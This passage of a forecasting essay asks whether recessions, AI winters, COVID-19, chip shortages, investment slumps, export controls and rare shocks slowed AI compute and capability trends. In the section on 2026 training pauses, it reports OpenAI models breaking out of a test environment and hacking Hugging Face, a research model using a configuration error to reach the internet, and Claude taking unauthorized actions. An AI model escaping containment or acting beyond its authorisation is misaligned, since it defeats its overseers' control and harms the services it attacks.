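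| 1975–85 | 21.6 | 3.2 years | two US recessions, most of the first AI winter |
| 1985–95 | 74.3 | 0.9 years | one US recession, second AI winter |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.1 years | dot-com crash, one US recession |

Computing became much cheaper in every decade, which is the best evidence for Jurvetson's view. Prices seem to have fallen more slowly in the decade from 1975, but the two decades before it had as many recessions and faster declines, so the oil shock and the recessions around it may not be the cause. The slowdown is also just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, and it starts at about the time Nordhaus switches from a formula based on memory and speed to benchmark programs, so some of it could come from the change of measure. Nordhaus couldn't work out the cause.

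The years after 1985 illustrate why a forecaster shouldn't adjust a trend only for bad luck. A forecaster in 1985 with forty years of data would have found an average fall of about 36% a year, which already included eight recessions and the slow decade. The actual rate over the next 21 years was about 67%, so her forecast for 2006 would have been too pessimistic by a factor of more than 600, even if she hadn't lowered the average further to allow for future recessions. This is only one case, and progress in other technologies could easily fall short of the forecast instead.

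The recession of 2001 did not visibly slow computing, but the evidence is too coarse to rule out a brief slowdown. Worldwide chip sales fell by roughly a third that year as the dot-com boom ended. Nordhaus's rate for 1995–2006 is somewhat lower than for the decade before, but the difference could be chance. The speed of the world's fastest supercomputer grew by about 87% a year between 1993 and 2006. Both figures are averages over more than ten years, so a bad year or two around 2001 would barely change them.

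Staniford (2010), in *Did the Great Recession Slow Moore's Law?*, found no particular slowing in processor improvement during the 2008 recession or just after it. He took the best score in each quarter on a standard set of tests for servers with two processors, separately for the two main manufacturers, Intel and AMD, and for two kinds of arithmetic. Between the third quarter of 2006 and the third quarter of 2010, all four measures improved by a factor of between 8 and just over 10, rising in jumps as new generations of chips came out.

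This is fairly convincing about the recession itself and less so about its aftermath. Staniford estimated that a new chip takes 18 to 24 months to design and bring to market, so a project cancelled in autumn 2008, when the crisis was at its worst, would have been due between spring and autumn 2010. His data end that summer. One of his readers suggested that there might have been few such cancellations because a chip company that stops spending on research soon loses its market to a competitor, so it will cut almost anything else first. That seems right for a recession that companies expect to survive, but Staniford presumed that some worse level of economic distress would interrupt progress.

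### The two AI winters

AI also depends on research funding, which was much less steady than the fall in computer prices. The first AI winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from about 1987 to 1993. Both followed promises that researchers couldn't keep. In 1965, for example, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

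In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and found that its results fell far short of what researchers had promised. After his report, most British AI groups lost their funding. The main American funder was ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which had given a few laboratories large grants with few conditions. Congress began to insist that military research serve military needs, and in the mid-1970s the agency, by then called DARPA, ended a speech-recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year.

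The second winter hit companies as well as universities. In the early 1980s, businesses invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many of these ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language that most AI researchers used. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same software for much less, and the market for Lisp machines, worth roughly half a billion dollars, collapsed. Expert systems were also expensive to maintain, and DARPA cut its AI spending again.

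These figures cover particular programmes and markets. Total spending on AI in either period is poorly documented, so the overall size of the cuts is uncertain.

Progress in computer hardware did not follow the AI winters. The first winter fell mostly in the slowest decade for computing progress since the Second World War, and the second fell in the fastest. AI accounted for so little of the computer industry's business that a loss of AI funding could hardly have slowed the industry. Rapid progress in ordinary computers even contributed to the second winter by helping to destroy the Lisp machine business. A forecaster who looked only at the price of computing in 1987 would have seen it continue to fall quickly while AI's most visible industry failed.

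Chess programs also kept improving. In 1978, in the middle of the first winter, the international master David Levy beat the best program of the day in a match, although he lost one game. In 1983 Belle earned the rank of master in the United States, which requires a rating of 2,200. By the end of the decade Deep Thought had a rating of about 2,550, roughly grandmaster strength, and in 1989 it beat Levy by four games to none.

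Chess ratings are the closest thing to a long record of AI capability before 2010, and they show no pause in either winter. But chess was unusually sheltered from the winters, because a handful of people could write a strong program and, for most of this period, the surest way to improve it was to search more positions on a faster computer. Much of the rise in chess ratings therefore reflects the same progress as the hardware series. The ratings are weak evidence about language or robotics, where researchers couldn't rely on faster computers for progress in the same way.

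Counts of AI papers are an unreliable guide to how much the second winter slowed research. During and after it, many researchers stopped calling their work AI and used names such as machine learning or knowledge-based systems, so a count would partly measure how fashionable the label was. Important work continued, including neural networks that read handwritten digits in 1989 and TD-Gammon, a program that taught itself to play backgammon very well, in 1992. But we can't observe the work that people would have done with more money.

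### Training compute before 2010

AI forecasters now extend training compute more often than any other series, so it would be the natural place to look for the effects of AI winters. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) summarizes a paper by Jaime Sevilla and co-authors, who estimated the training compute of more than 120 systems since the early 1950s. By their estimates, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010.

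Most systems in the series date from after 2010, and at most a handful come from each AI winter, too few to show what happened to compute growth in those periods. At the usual pace, compute would grow about twelvefold in six years. If a winter halved that pace, systems at the end of the six years would use about 3.5 times less compute than they would have at the usual pace. Individual systems can differ by far more than that for reasons unrelated to any trend. After 2015, when there is much more data, the largest corporate models used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other notable models of the same year.

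The way systems were chosen for the dataset could also hide a slowdown. Epoch AI describes them as milestones, chosen because they were historically influential, improved on the best existing results or collected more than 1,000 citations. If an AI winter ended most ordinary projects but spared a few outstanding ones, the series would look as if nothing had happened. An ambitious project that lost its funding before it produced anything would also be missing.

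Nordhaus's average of 45% a year after 1945 means that the computation a dollar could buy doubled about every 18 months, while training compute in this series doubled every 20 months. A research group could therefore have kept up with the trend for decades on a flat budget, just by replacing its computers. This probably explains why cuts in AI funding had so little visible effect on the technical measures. Customers of the wider computer industry were paying for the growth that those measures recorded, so it didn't depend on AI funding. Since about 2010, training compute has grown much too fast for cheaper hardware alone to explain, so the trend no longer has the same protection from funding cuts.

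### Do financial crises leave a trace?

Erich Grunewald guessed that only one in ten severe depressions would derail AI, partly because he had seen little sign that past financial crises had any effect.

He is right about technical performance since 1945. Computing kept getting cheaper through a long series of recessions, the best servers improved without slowing through 2008 and 2009, and the much faster growth in training compute began within a year or two of the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Sales and funding were less steady. Chip sales fell sharply in 2001, and AI grants and the Lisp machine market shrank during the AI winters, though more because of disappointment with AI than the state of the economy. Staniford mentions finding clear drops in patent filings after major economic setbacks. He guessed that companies were dropping their least valuable patents, which would fit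 the steady progress in chips.

Grunewald's estimate concerns severe depressions, and the 1930s are the only example in the computing record, because none of the recessions since 1945 was a severe depression. If one in ten severe depressions derails progress, as Grunewald estimates, the chance that a single one does no harm is 90%. If one in two does, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures imply, the chance is 50%. So even if the Depression did no harm to computing, that would favour Grunewald's estimate by less than two to one, and there are too few machines from the 1930s to be sure that it did no harm.

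A forecaster who extends a hardware trend from after 1945 therefore has good reason not to subtract anything for recessions like those of 2001 and 2008, since her data covers both and neither left a visible mark on the trend. She would need a reason from outside the history of computing to ignore a second Great Depression.

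## Did COVID-19, the chip shortage and later setbacks slow AI after 2010?

Most AI forecasts extend data series that start in 2010 or later, so these series don't cover a depression or a world war. They do cover milder setbacks: the COVID-19 recession of 2020, the chip shortage of 2020–2023, a fall in private AI investment in 2022 and 2023, and the US controls on chip exports to China that began in October 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in 2026.

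The table below lists the data series that forecasters now extend. Epoch AI estimated the growth of training compute from 428 notable models. The rates for frontier language models and for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The investment figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. METR published the time-horizon rates in January 2026.

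| Series | First year | Latest growth rate | Setbacks inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models | 2010 | 4.4-fold a year | COVID-19, chip shortage, investment fall, export controls |
| Training compute, frontier language models | 2020 | 5-fold a year | COVID-19 (at the very start), chip shortage, investment fall, export controls |
| Private AI investment | 2013 | 127.5% in 2025, about 34% a year since 2019 | COVID-19, chip shortage, investment fall, export controls |
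| METR time horizon | 2019 | doubling every 196 days since 2019, every 89 days since 2024 | COVID-19, chip shortage, investment fall, export controls |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score | 2023 | 14 points a year since September 2024 | end of the chip shortage and investment fall, export controls, pauses of 2026 |

The index's rate of 14 points a year and METR's 89-day doubling time both cover only the period since 2024, after the chip shortage and the fall in investment had ended.

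### The growth rate of training compute

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated from about 15 systems that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. In 2022 Epoch AI used roughly ten times as many systems and found a doubling time closer to six months, or about fourfold growth a year. Estimates have been fairly stable since then. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* put growth from 2010 to May 2024 at 4.1-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6.

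The 4.4-fold figure in the table uses data up to September 2025. Epoch AI's own regression on those data gives 4.7-fold (4.3 to 5.2), and Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference. Over a five-year forecast, the gap between the two rates equals less than three months of growth.

These averages cover all notable models, including small academic ones. Among models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out, growth was faster, at 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but it slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. One plausible explanation, according to Epoch AI, is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI's main estimate puts the slowdown between October 2016 and August 2019, before the pandemic, though one of the alternative curves it tried allows a date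 as late as June 2020.

### COVID-19

If the pandemic held back the largest training runs, the effect should appear in the months after May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Growth does seem to have stalled then, since no model in Epoch AI's table published in the next 14 months used even a third as much compute. In August 2021 the Israeli company AI21 Labs published Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which used more compute than GPT-3, and seven more models published by the end of the year used at least a third of GPT-3's compute.

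But long waits for a new record are normal in this series. There were six of more than a year between 2010 and 2025:

| Record holder | Published | Months until another model passed it | Setbacks during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN LM (Johns Hopkins) | September 2010 | 20 | none of those above |
| DistBelief NNLM (Google) | January 2013 | 17 | none of those above |
| GNMT (Google) | September 2016 | 19 | none of those above |
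| ResNeXt-101 (Facebook) | May 2018 | 16 | none of those above |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 14 | COVID-19, chip shortage |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 14 | export controls |

The wait for a new record after GPT-3 was shorter than all four waits before the pandemic. The record had also just risen about 36-fold between September 2019 and May 2020, which would take more than two years at the usual pace, so some pause was likely even without a pandemic.

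It is less clear how soon the record returned to trend. Epoch AI estimates that Google's FLAN, from September 2021, used 6.5 times as much compute as GPT-3, about what 15 months of growth at 4.4-fold a year would give. That estimate is doubtful, because FLAN was a fine-tuned version of the model behind Google's LaMDA chatbot, for which Epoch lists less than a fifth as much compute. Without FLAN, the record was still only half the trend level when Google published PaLM in April 2022, but it had caught up by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023. These comparisons start from GPT-3, which was unusually large for its date, so they probably exaggerate the shortfall.

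Epoch AI made a similar check by projecting forward from GPT-3's compute, assuming it grew fourfold each year. This gives $1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for March 2023 and $4 \times 10^{25}$ for December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the largest models released in those months, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, used $2 \times 10^{25}$ and $5 \times 10^{25}$. If the pandemic slowed growth in the largest training runs, the loss was not visible by 2023.

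The average over all notable models shows no lasting loss either. These models grew 3.2-fold a year from 2010 to June 2020, and including the next four years raised the estimate to 4.1-fold. A year's standstill around 2020 that was never made up should have lowered the fitted rate by roughly a tenth on a logarithmic scale. Half of the models in the later, 428-model table date from before mid-2021, so 2020 and 2021 have close to the greatest influence on the slope. The number of notable models in the table fell from about 38 in 2019 to 32 in 2020, then rose to 62 in 2021, but a dip that small could easily be chance.

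One slowdown fits the pandemic's timing. Growth among the ten largest language models fell to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, although the date could be anywhere from April 2019 to December 2021. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that language models, which started out far smaller than the largest AI systems of other kinds, grew faster until they caught up in size. This seems more likely than a pandemic effect, because growth stayed near fivefold after the pandemic instead of returning to its earlier pace.

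The other series add little evidence. Private AI investment rose from $58 billion in 2019 to $74 billion in 2020, then almost doubled to $145 billion in 2021. METR's time-horizon series has only four models from 2019 to early 2023 (GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), so even a year-long stall would be hard to see. The Epoch Capabilities Index starts too late to help.

The pandemic was a weak test of whether recessions slow AI. Governments in rich countries replaced much of the income households and firms lost, and the US recession officially lasted two months. People also worked, studied and shopped online, which raised demand for services from the companies that owned the largest computing clusters. A recession that began with a collapse in technology spending would put those companies under financial pressure.

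Training runs were also cheap in 2020. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 at a few million dollars, which a large technology company could afford even in a very bad year. Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so a run at the same position on that trend five years later would cost about 500 times as much. Forecasters therefore have some reason to expect little harm from a similar pandemic with similar government support, but they can't infer from COVID-19 how AI would fare in a recession that left its funders short of money.

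### The chip shortage

From late 2020, carmakers and electronics firms couldn't buy enough chips, and some types stayed scarce into 2023. The shortage could have been a more direct threat to AI than the recession because, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), compute growth since 2018 has probably come mainly from putting more hardware in each training cluster.

The largest training runs still grew quickly during the chip shortage. From GNMT in 2016 to GPT-3 in May 2020, the record for training compute rose about 2.9-fold a year. It rose 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in March 2023, a period that covers most of the shortage, and 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. These rates depend heavily on which models start and end each period, so the differences between them mean little. But if the shortage had delayed AI by a year or more, the middle rate should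 have been well below the other two.

The chip shortage probably raised some of AI developers' costs and delayed some orders, but there is no sign of this in the compute series. The likely reason is that the worst shortages were of older, cheaper chips, such as those that control car windows and washing machines. AI processors come from the most advanced production lines, and AI developers were small customers at the time who could pay high prices.

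The 2023 shortage of AI chips had a different cause. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, developers wanted far more processors than Nvidia, the main supplier, could deliver. Yet the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew at roughly sixfold a year in 2023, compared with 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. Compute might have grown even faster without the shortage, but a fitted trend can't show that.

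Forecasters who separately lowered their forecasts to allow for another chip shortage like that of 2020–2023 would therefore probably not be double counting, but the record supports almost no reduction. This episode is little guide to the effects of a shortage that stopped production of the most advanced chips.

### The fall in private investment

The investment slump is easy to see, unlike any effects of the pandemic and the chip shortage. Private AI investment fell 28% in two years, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $113.0 billion in 2022 and $104.3 billion in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's revised figures. It recovered to $151.5 billion in 2024 and jumped to $344.7 billion in 2025. The revisions are small. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) put the 2024 rise at 44.5%, compared with 45.2% in the revised figures.

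Corporate investment as a whole fell further. This broader measure also includes mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings, and it dropped 44%, from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023. It also allows a rough check on whether the lost ground came back. Between 2013 and 2019 the total grew about 39% a year, and extending that rate gives the middle column:

| Year | Corporate AI investment on the 2013–2019 trend | Actual |
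|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $198 billion | $361 billion |
| 2022 | $275 billion | $253 billion |
| 2023 | $381 billion | $201 billion |
| 2024 | $528 billion | $253 billion |
| 2025 | $732 billion | $582 billion |

In 2021, investment was above its trend line of 39% growth a year. It fell to about half the trend level in 2023 and 2024, then recovered to a fifth below it by 2025. Much of the fall from 2021 reversed an exceptional boom, so it would be wrong to count all of it as damage. Growth of 39% a year was also always going to be hard to sustain, so the 2025 shortfall is not much of a failure.

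Private investment is the clearest case in the recent record where a separate discount could count a setback twice. It grew about 21% a year on average from 2019 to 2024, and that average includes the slump. Someone who extended this rate in early 2025 and then subtracted more for the risk of another such slump would have been double counting. Her forecast would also have been far too low, since even 21% growth would have brought investment to only about $183 billion in 2025, roughly half the actual total. Including 2025 raises the average to 34%. That one extraordinary year changes the average so much that the choice of end date matters more than any reasonable discount for a slump.

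The slump had no visible effect on the largest training runs. While private investment was falling, the record for training compute rose 20-fold in the 20 months from PaLM to Gemini Ultra, compared with 12-fold at the usual rate. No model passed Gemini Ultra for the next 14 months, which could be a delayed effect. But Grok 3, which xAI published in February 2025, used seven times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, slightly more than the usual rate implied.

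The two series could diverge because they reflect different sources of money. Stanford HAI's private series counts investments such as venture capital rounds in AI companies. It doesn't count what Google spent on PaLM and Gemini, which came from the company's own revenue. Many AI start-ups had trouble raising money in 2022 and 2023, while the companies behind the largest models kept spending. The episode therefore gives little evidence of what would happen in a slump in which the largest developers cut back.

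### Export controls

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The worldwide compute record shows no change plausibly attributable to the restrictions. GPT-4 came out five months later, and since then only OpenAI, Google and xAI have set new records in Epoch AI's table. All three are American, so they were free to buy the chips.

The controls would be more likely to affect Chinese models. In December 2021 Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory published ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which used about $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, half the world record on Epoch AI's figures. No Chinese model in the table used more compute than Titan until Alibaba's Qwen-72B, 23 months later. By then the largest American model had used about 17 times as much as Qwen-72B.

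The controls may have prolonged this apparent stall, but they didn't start it, because more than nine of the 23 months came before them. Even after the controls began, Chinese companies could buy modified Nvidia chips that fell slightly below the legal limits, until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023.

Chinese models then appeared to catch up. In August 2024 the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-4-Plus, trained with an estimated $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, over 70% of the world record at the time. No Chinese model had passed it by September 2025, when the table ends, and by then the record was 14 times the GLM-4-Plus figure. I put little weight on the August 2024 peak, though.

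The figure for GLM-4-Plus may be too high, because Epoch AI's estimate for GLM 4.5, which Zhipu AI released a year later, is about an eighth as large.

Whether a trend already accounts for export controls therefore depends on whose progress it tracks. A worldwide trend includes no measurable slowdown from the controls, because the leading companies didn't need the chips that China lost. A trend fitted only to Chinese models may well include one, so a forecaster who subtracted again for equally severe controls could be counting their effect twice.

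### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI responded by stopping some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). When it announced this on August 18, smaller training continued, but its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, were still on hold. OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its "Path to Astra" (September 2026).

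OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models and resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

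Anthropic's pause covered its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported that it lasted several weeks and that most of this training had resumed by September 1. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since restarted the rest. In October, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that the company had also delayed the initial training of a new base model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. This was probably a separate delay, since it had a different cause and affected a different stage of training.

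| Developer | What stopped | Length | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training, after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | Yes, in August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes, on October 1 |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nearly two months until a replacement | Yes, on November 17 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Mostly, by September 1 |
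| Anthropic | Initial training of a new base model | More than a month | Apparently, by October |

Annual trend data can't show interruptions this short. At 4.4-fold a year, training compute grows by less than 5% in 11 days and by about 15% in five weeks, and estimates for a single model can easily be wrong by more than that. If a five-week pause delayed capabilities by five weeks, METR's time horizon would be about a quarter shorter than otherwise, at its recent doubling time of 89 days, and the Epoch Capabilities Index would be a little over one point lower. Developers release leading models months apart, so even these gaps would be hard to tell from ordinary variation in release dates.

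Much longer interruptions could also go unnoticed for a while. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.4-fold a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8. If growth had stopped for 12 of those 27 months and never caught up, the rate would have been about 2.3-fold a year, which is still within that interval.

Repeated pauses would be easier to detect. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days in one quarter, although the first was only partial. If every developer lost 25 days of growth each quarter and never made them up, growth would fall from 4.4-fold a year to about 2.9-fold, and a few years of data would show the slowdown. Developers have reasons to avoid such pauses. Anthropic, for example, warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A trend fitted to data ending in 2025 doesn't account for routine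 pauses, so a forecaster who expects them can lower the forecast without double-counting.

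## Is the period since 2010 too short and calm to reveal rare large shocks?

From 2010 to 2025 there was no war between great powers, no pandemic as deadly as the influenza of 1918 and no depression, so a forecaster can allow for such shocks separately without double counting. To do that, she needs to estimate how likely they are, and 16 years of data are far too few for that.

### Sixteen years without an event

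If a shock has the same chance $p$ of happening each year, whatever happened the year before, the chance that $n$ years contain none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Yearly chance of the shock | Chance that 16 years contain none | Chance that 50 years contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 78% |
| 1% | 85% | 61% |
| 2% | 72% | 36% |
| 5% | 44% | 8% |

Most periods as short as the one since 2010 would not include a once-in-a-century shock. Nearly half would not include even a shock with a 5% yearly chance, or about five per century. A period without such a shock is only about 1.2 times as likely if the yearly chance is 1% as it is if the chance is 2%, so it barely helps a forecaster choose between the two.

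Statisticians often report the highest rate that the data don't rule out. By the usual 95% standard, this is the rate at which a completely quiet window would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{16} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17$$

The record since 2010 is therefore compatible with a shock about every six years. The upper bound on the annual probability of a shock would fall to 1% only after about 300 years without one.

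A forecaster also needs a best estimate. The observed frequency is zero, which nobody would accept as the true chance of a great-power war. The standard remedy is to combine the data with a prior, meaning an estimate that she held before looking at them. Laplace's rule of succession is the simplest version. After $s$ events in $n$ years, it puts the chance of an event next year at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{0+1}{16+2} \approx 5.6\%$$

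The rule assumes that every yearly chance from zero to 100% is equally plausible, so its estimate before any data is 50%, which is implausibly high for a world war. The result also depends on the unit of time. If she treats the 16 years as one trial instead of 16, the rule gives a one-in-three chance of a shock in the next 16 years, or about 2.5% a year.

A gamma prior lets her include older evidence. It is equivalent to having already seen $a$ events in $b$ years, so her new estimate is $(a+s)/(b+n)$. If her older evidence amounts to one event in 100 years, the estimate is 1/116, or 0.86%.

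| Starting assumption | Yearly chance before the data | After 16 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 50% | 5.6% |
| Gamma prior worth 3 events in 100 years | 3% | 2.6% |
| Gamma prior worth 1 event in 100 years | 1% | 0.86% |
| Gamma prior worth 0.1 events in 10 years | 1% | 0.38% |

The last two rows both start from 1%, but the forecaster holds that estimate more firmly in one than in the other. The four final estimates differ by a factor of about 15, even though they use the same data. So people who dismiss large shocks because none has hit AI since 2010 are relying on their priors, as are people who put the risk at several percent a year. Both need evidence from a longer stretch of history to narrow the disagreement.

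### How often large shocks happen

Wars have the best records. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested whether a very simple model could have produced the 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003. In the model, wars start at a constant average rate and their death tolls follow a power law. Under the fitted power law, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. The model matched the record well. It implies a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million), or roughly 0.6% a year.

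Clauset tested whether the world has grown more peaceful since 1945 by counting large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. One began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. When he simulated histories in which the risk never changed, 62% of them contained a stretch of 64 years at least as quiet. He calculated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another century before it became statistically significant evidence of a change. Since 64 fairly quiet years can't establish that large wars have become rarer, the 16 years since 2010 can't either.

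Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, gives the long peace more weight than Clauset does. Over the last few centuries, great powers have fought each other about twice a century. At a constant risk of 2% a year, the chance of no such war between 1945 and 2022 is 21%, low enough that Clare counts the peace as some evidence that the risk has fallen. He adds that nuclear weapons have made a great-power war more destructive and that globalization has made peace more profitable. His 21% is lower than Clauset's 62% partly because it covers one specific 77-year stretch, while Clauset estimated how often a quiet stretch would occur anywhere in 181 years. Clauset's method could also miss a moderate fall in the risk, so 2% a year may well be too high for great-power wars today.

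Other estimates don't settle the matter. Coulson's *On (the Likelihood of) War* used a different catalogue of conflicts, found no decline in war, and concluded that large-scale war could break out more than once in ninety years. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043 (about 3% a year) and a 23% chance of a third world war by 2050 (about 1% a year). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected these predictions but gave them little credence because the forecasters had no money at stake.

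The rate of extreme pandemics has changed over time. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) compiles 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and measures the intensity of each by the share of the world's population it killed per year. The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has ranged from about 0.25% to 1.9%. It is about 0.25%, or once in 400 years, if new epidemics appear at the rate they did from 2000 to 2019. Marani and colleagues think this chance could triple in the coming decades as more diseases spread from animals to people. They also say that short records were one reason earlier researchers missed how likely extreme epidemics are, and critics make the same complaint about the short record behind AI trends.

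Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite this work for a risk of about 1% a year, or 18% over twenty years. They get the 1% by treating the possible tripling as if it had already happened and then rounding up. The estimate for today's risk gives about 5% over twenty years.

Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 comes about once in 59 years, so three in four 16-year periods would contain none. The period since 2010 included COVID-19, so it was less calm than usual for pandemics.

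Insurers and forecasters disagree about how likely deadlier pandemics are. *Pandemic risk*, a 2017 paper on expected losses from influenza, reports that a modelling exercise for the insurance industry put the yearly chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1.0%. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a good record on short-term forecasts) estimated the chance of a pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by 2050. The median estimate for a natural pathogen was 5% among the experts and 1.7% among the superforecasters. For a genetically engineered pathogen, the medians were 8% and 1.5%. Together these come to roughly 0.5% a year for the experts and 0.1% for the superforecasters. No historical rate exists for engineered pandemics, so a longer record wouldn't resolve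 that part of the disagreement.

The rate of depressions is the hardest to estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest about 0.5% a year, which fits their count of one depression that visibly slowed technology in about 200 years of American history. They point out that US patent applications fell by more than 40% in the 1930s and didn't regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, although people kept inventing a great deal. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.8% a year.

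| Event | Basis of the estimate | Yearly chance | Chance that 16 years contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | About two a century | 2% | 72% |
| War as deadly as the Second World War | Clauset | 0.6% | 91% |
| Epidemic as intense as 1918 | Marani and colleagues | 0.25% | 96% |
| Influenza on the scale of 1918 | *Pandemic risk* | 0.5–1.0% | 85–92% |
| Depression that slows technology | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 0.5% | 92% |

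If these risks are independent, the chance of 16 years without a great-power war, a pandemic like that of 1918 or a depression is between 57% and 64%, depending on the pandemic estimate. So even if all these rates are right, a period of that length will more likely than not contain none of these shocks, and their absence can be explained without assuming that the world has become safer.

This arithmetic simplifies by assuming a constant yearly chance. Hill, Tildesley and House (2017), in *Evidence for history-dependence of influenza pandemic emergence*, studied the gaps between influenza pandemics since 1700. Under eight of nine sets of assumptions, they found that the chance of a new pandemic depends on how long ago the last one came, but they stress that the data are limited. Coulson also found that wars don't break out at random, although a constant rate fitted Clauset's data. The rates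 in the table are good enough to show that a quiet window is unremarkable, but they may not be accurate to the nearest tenth of a percent.

### Two warnings from finance

Economists have dealt with the same difficulty in financial data. Mexico fixed the peso to the US dollar from 1954 to 1976, yet for years peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. An economist with only pre-1976 data might have concluded that savers were systematically wrong to keep demanding compensation for a devaluation that never came. In August 1976 the government let the peso float, and it soon lost more than a third of its value. Economists now speak of a peso problem when people sensibly allow for a rare event that the available data don't contain.

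A forecaster who makes an allowance for a great-power war is in a similar position to those savers. She will look slightly too pessimistic in every year without such a war, and a long run of those years doesn't prove her wrong. But someone whose allowance is ten times too large could also say that the disaster hasn't come yet. The forecaster can therefore justify her allowance only with evidence from outside the quiet period about how often such wars happen.

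The economist Robert Barro supplied evidence of that kind in 2006 for a related puzzle. Over the twentieth century, American shares outperformed safe government debt by far more than standard theories of risk could easily explain. Barro argued that investors had been allowing for economic disasters, most of which happened outside the United States. Across 35 countries he counted falls of at least 15% in output per person, and put the chance that a country would enter such a disaster at about 1.7% a year. Many came during the world wars and the Great Depression, and an analyst who studied only the United States after 1945 would have found none.

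His rate shouldn't be used directly in an AI forecast because it applies to a single country, and a collapse in one country doesn't necessarily stop AI development elsewhere. But forecasters can use his method, which estimates how often disasters happen from wider history instead of inferring it from the successful series.

Another bias arises when analysts can study only the survivors. In 1995 the financial economists Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Stephen Ross imagined stock markets whose prices move up and down with no tendency to rise. Each market closes for good if its price falls to a certain floor. After a century, the markets still open will have risen on average, because those that hit the floor have closed. An analyst with data only on the surviving markets would wrongly conclude that share prices tend to rise. Real markets have also closed, and investors lost everything in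 St Petersburg after the revolution of 1917 and in Shanghai after 1949.

Surviving markets also appear to recover well from bad times, because those that came close to the floor and didn't rise again probably closed. If technologies drop out of the record in the same way, selection could explain some of the evidence that they regain lost ground after a shock.

AI forecasters chose their data series partly because it had grown. If training compute had stalled in 2014, few people would now extend it to predict AGI. The fitted growth rate may therefore be somewhat too high. This selection doesn't bias the rates of wars and epidemics above, because historians record those events whether or not AI advances.

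### A longer window

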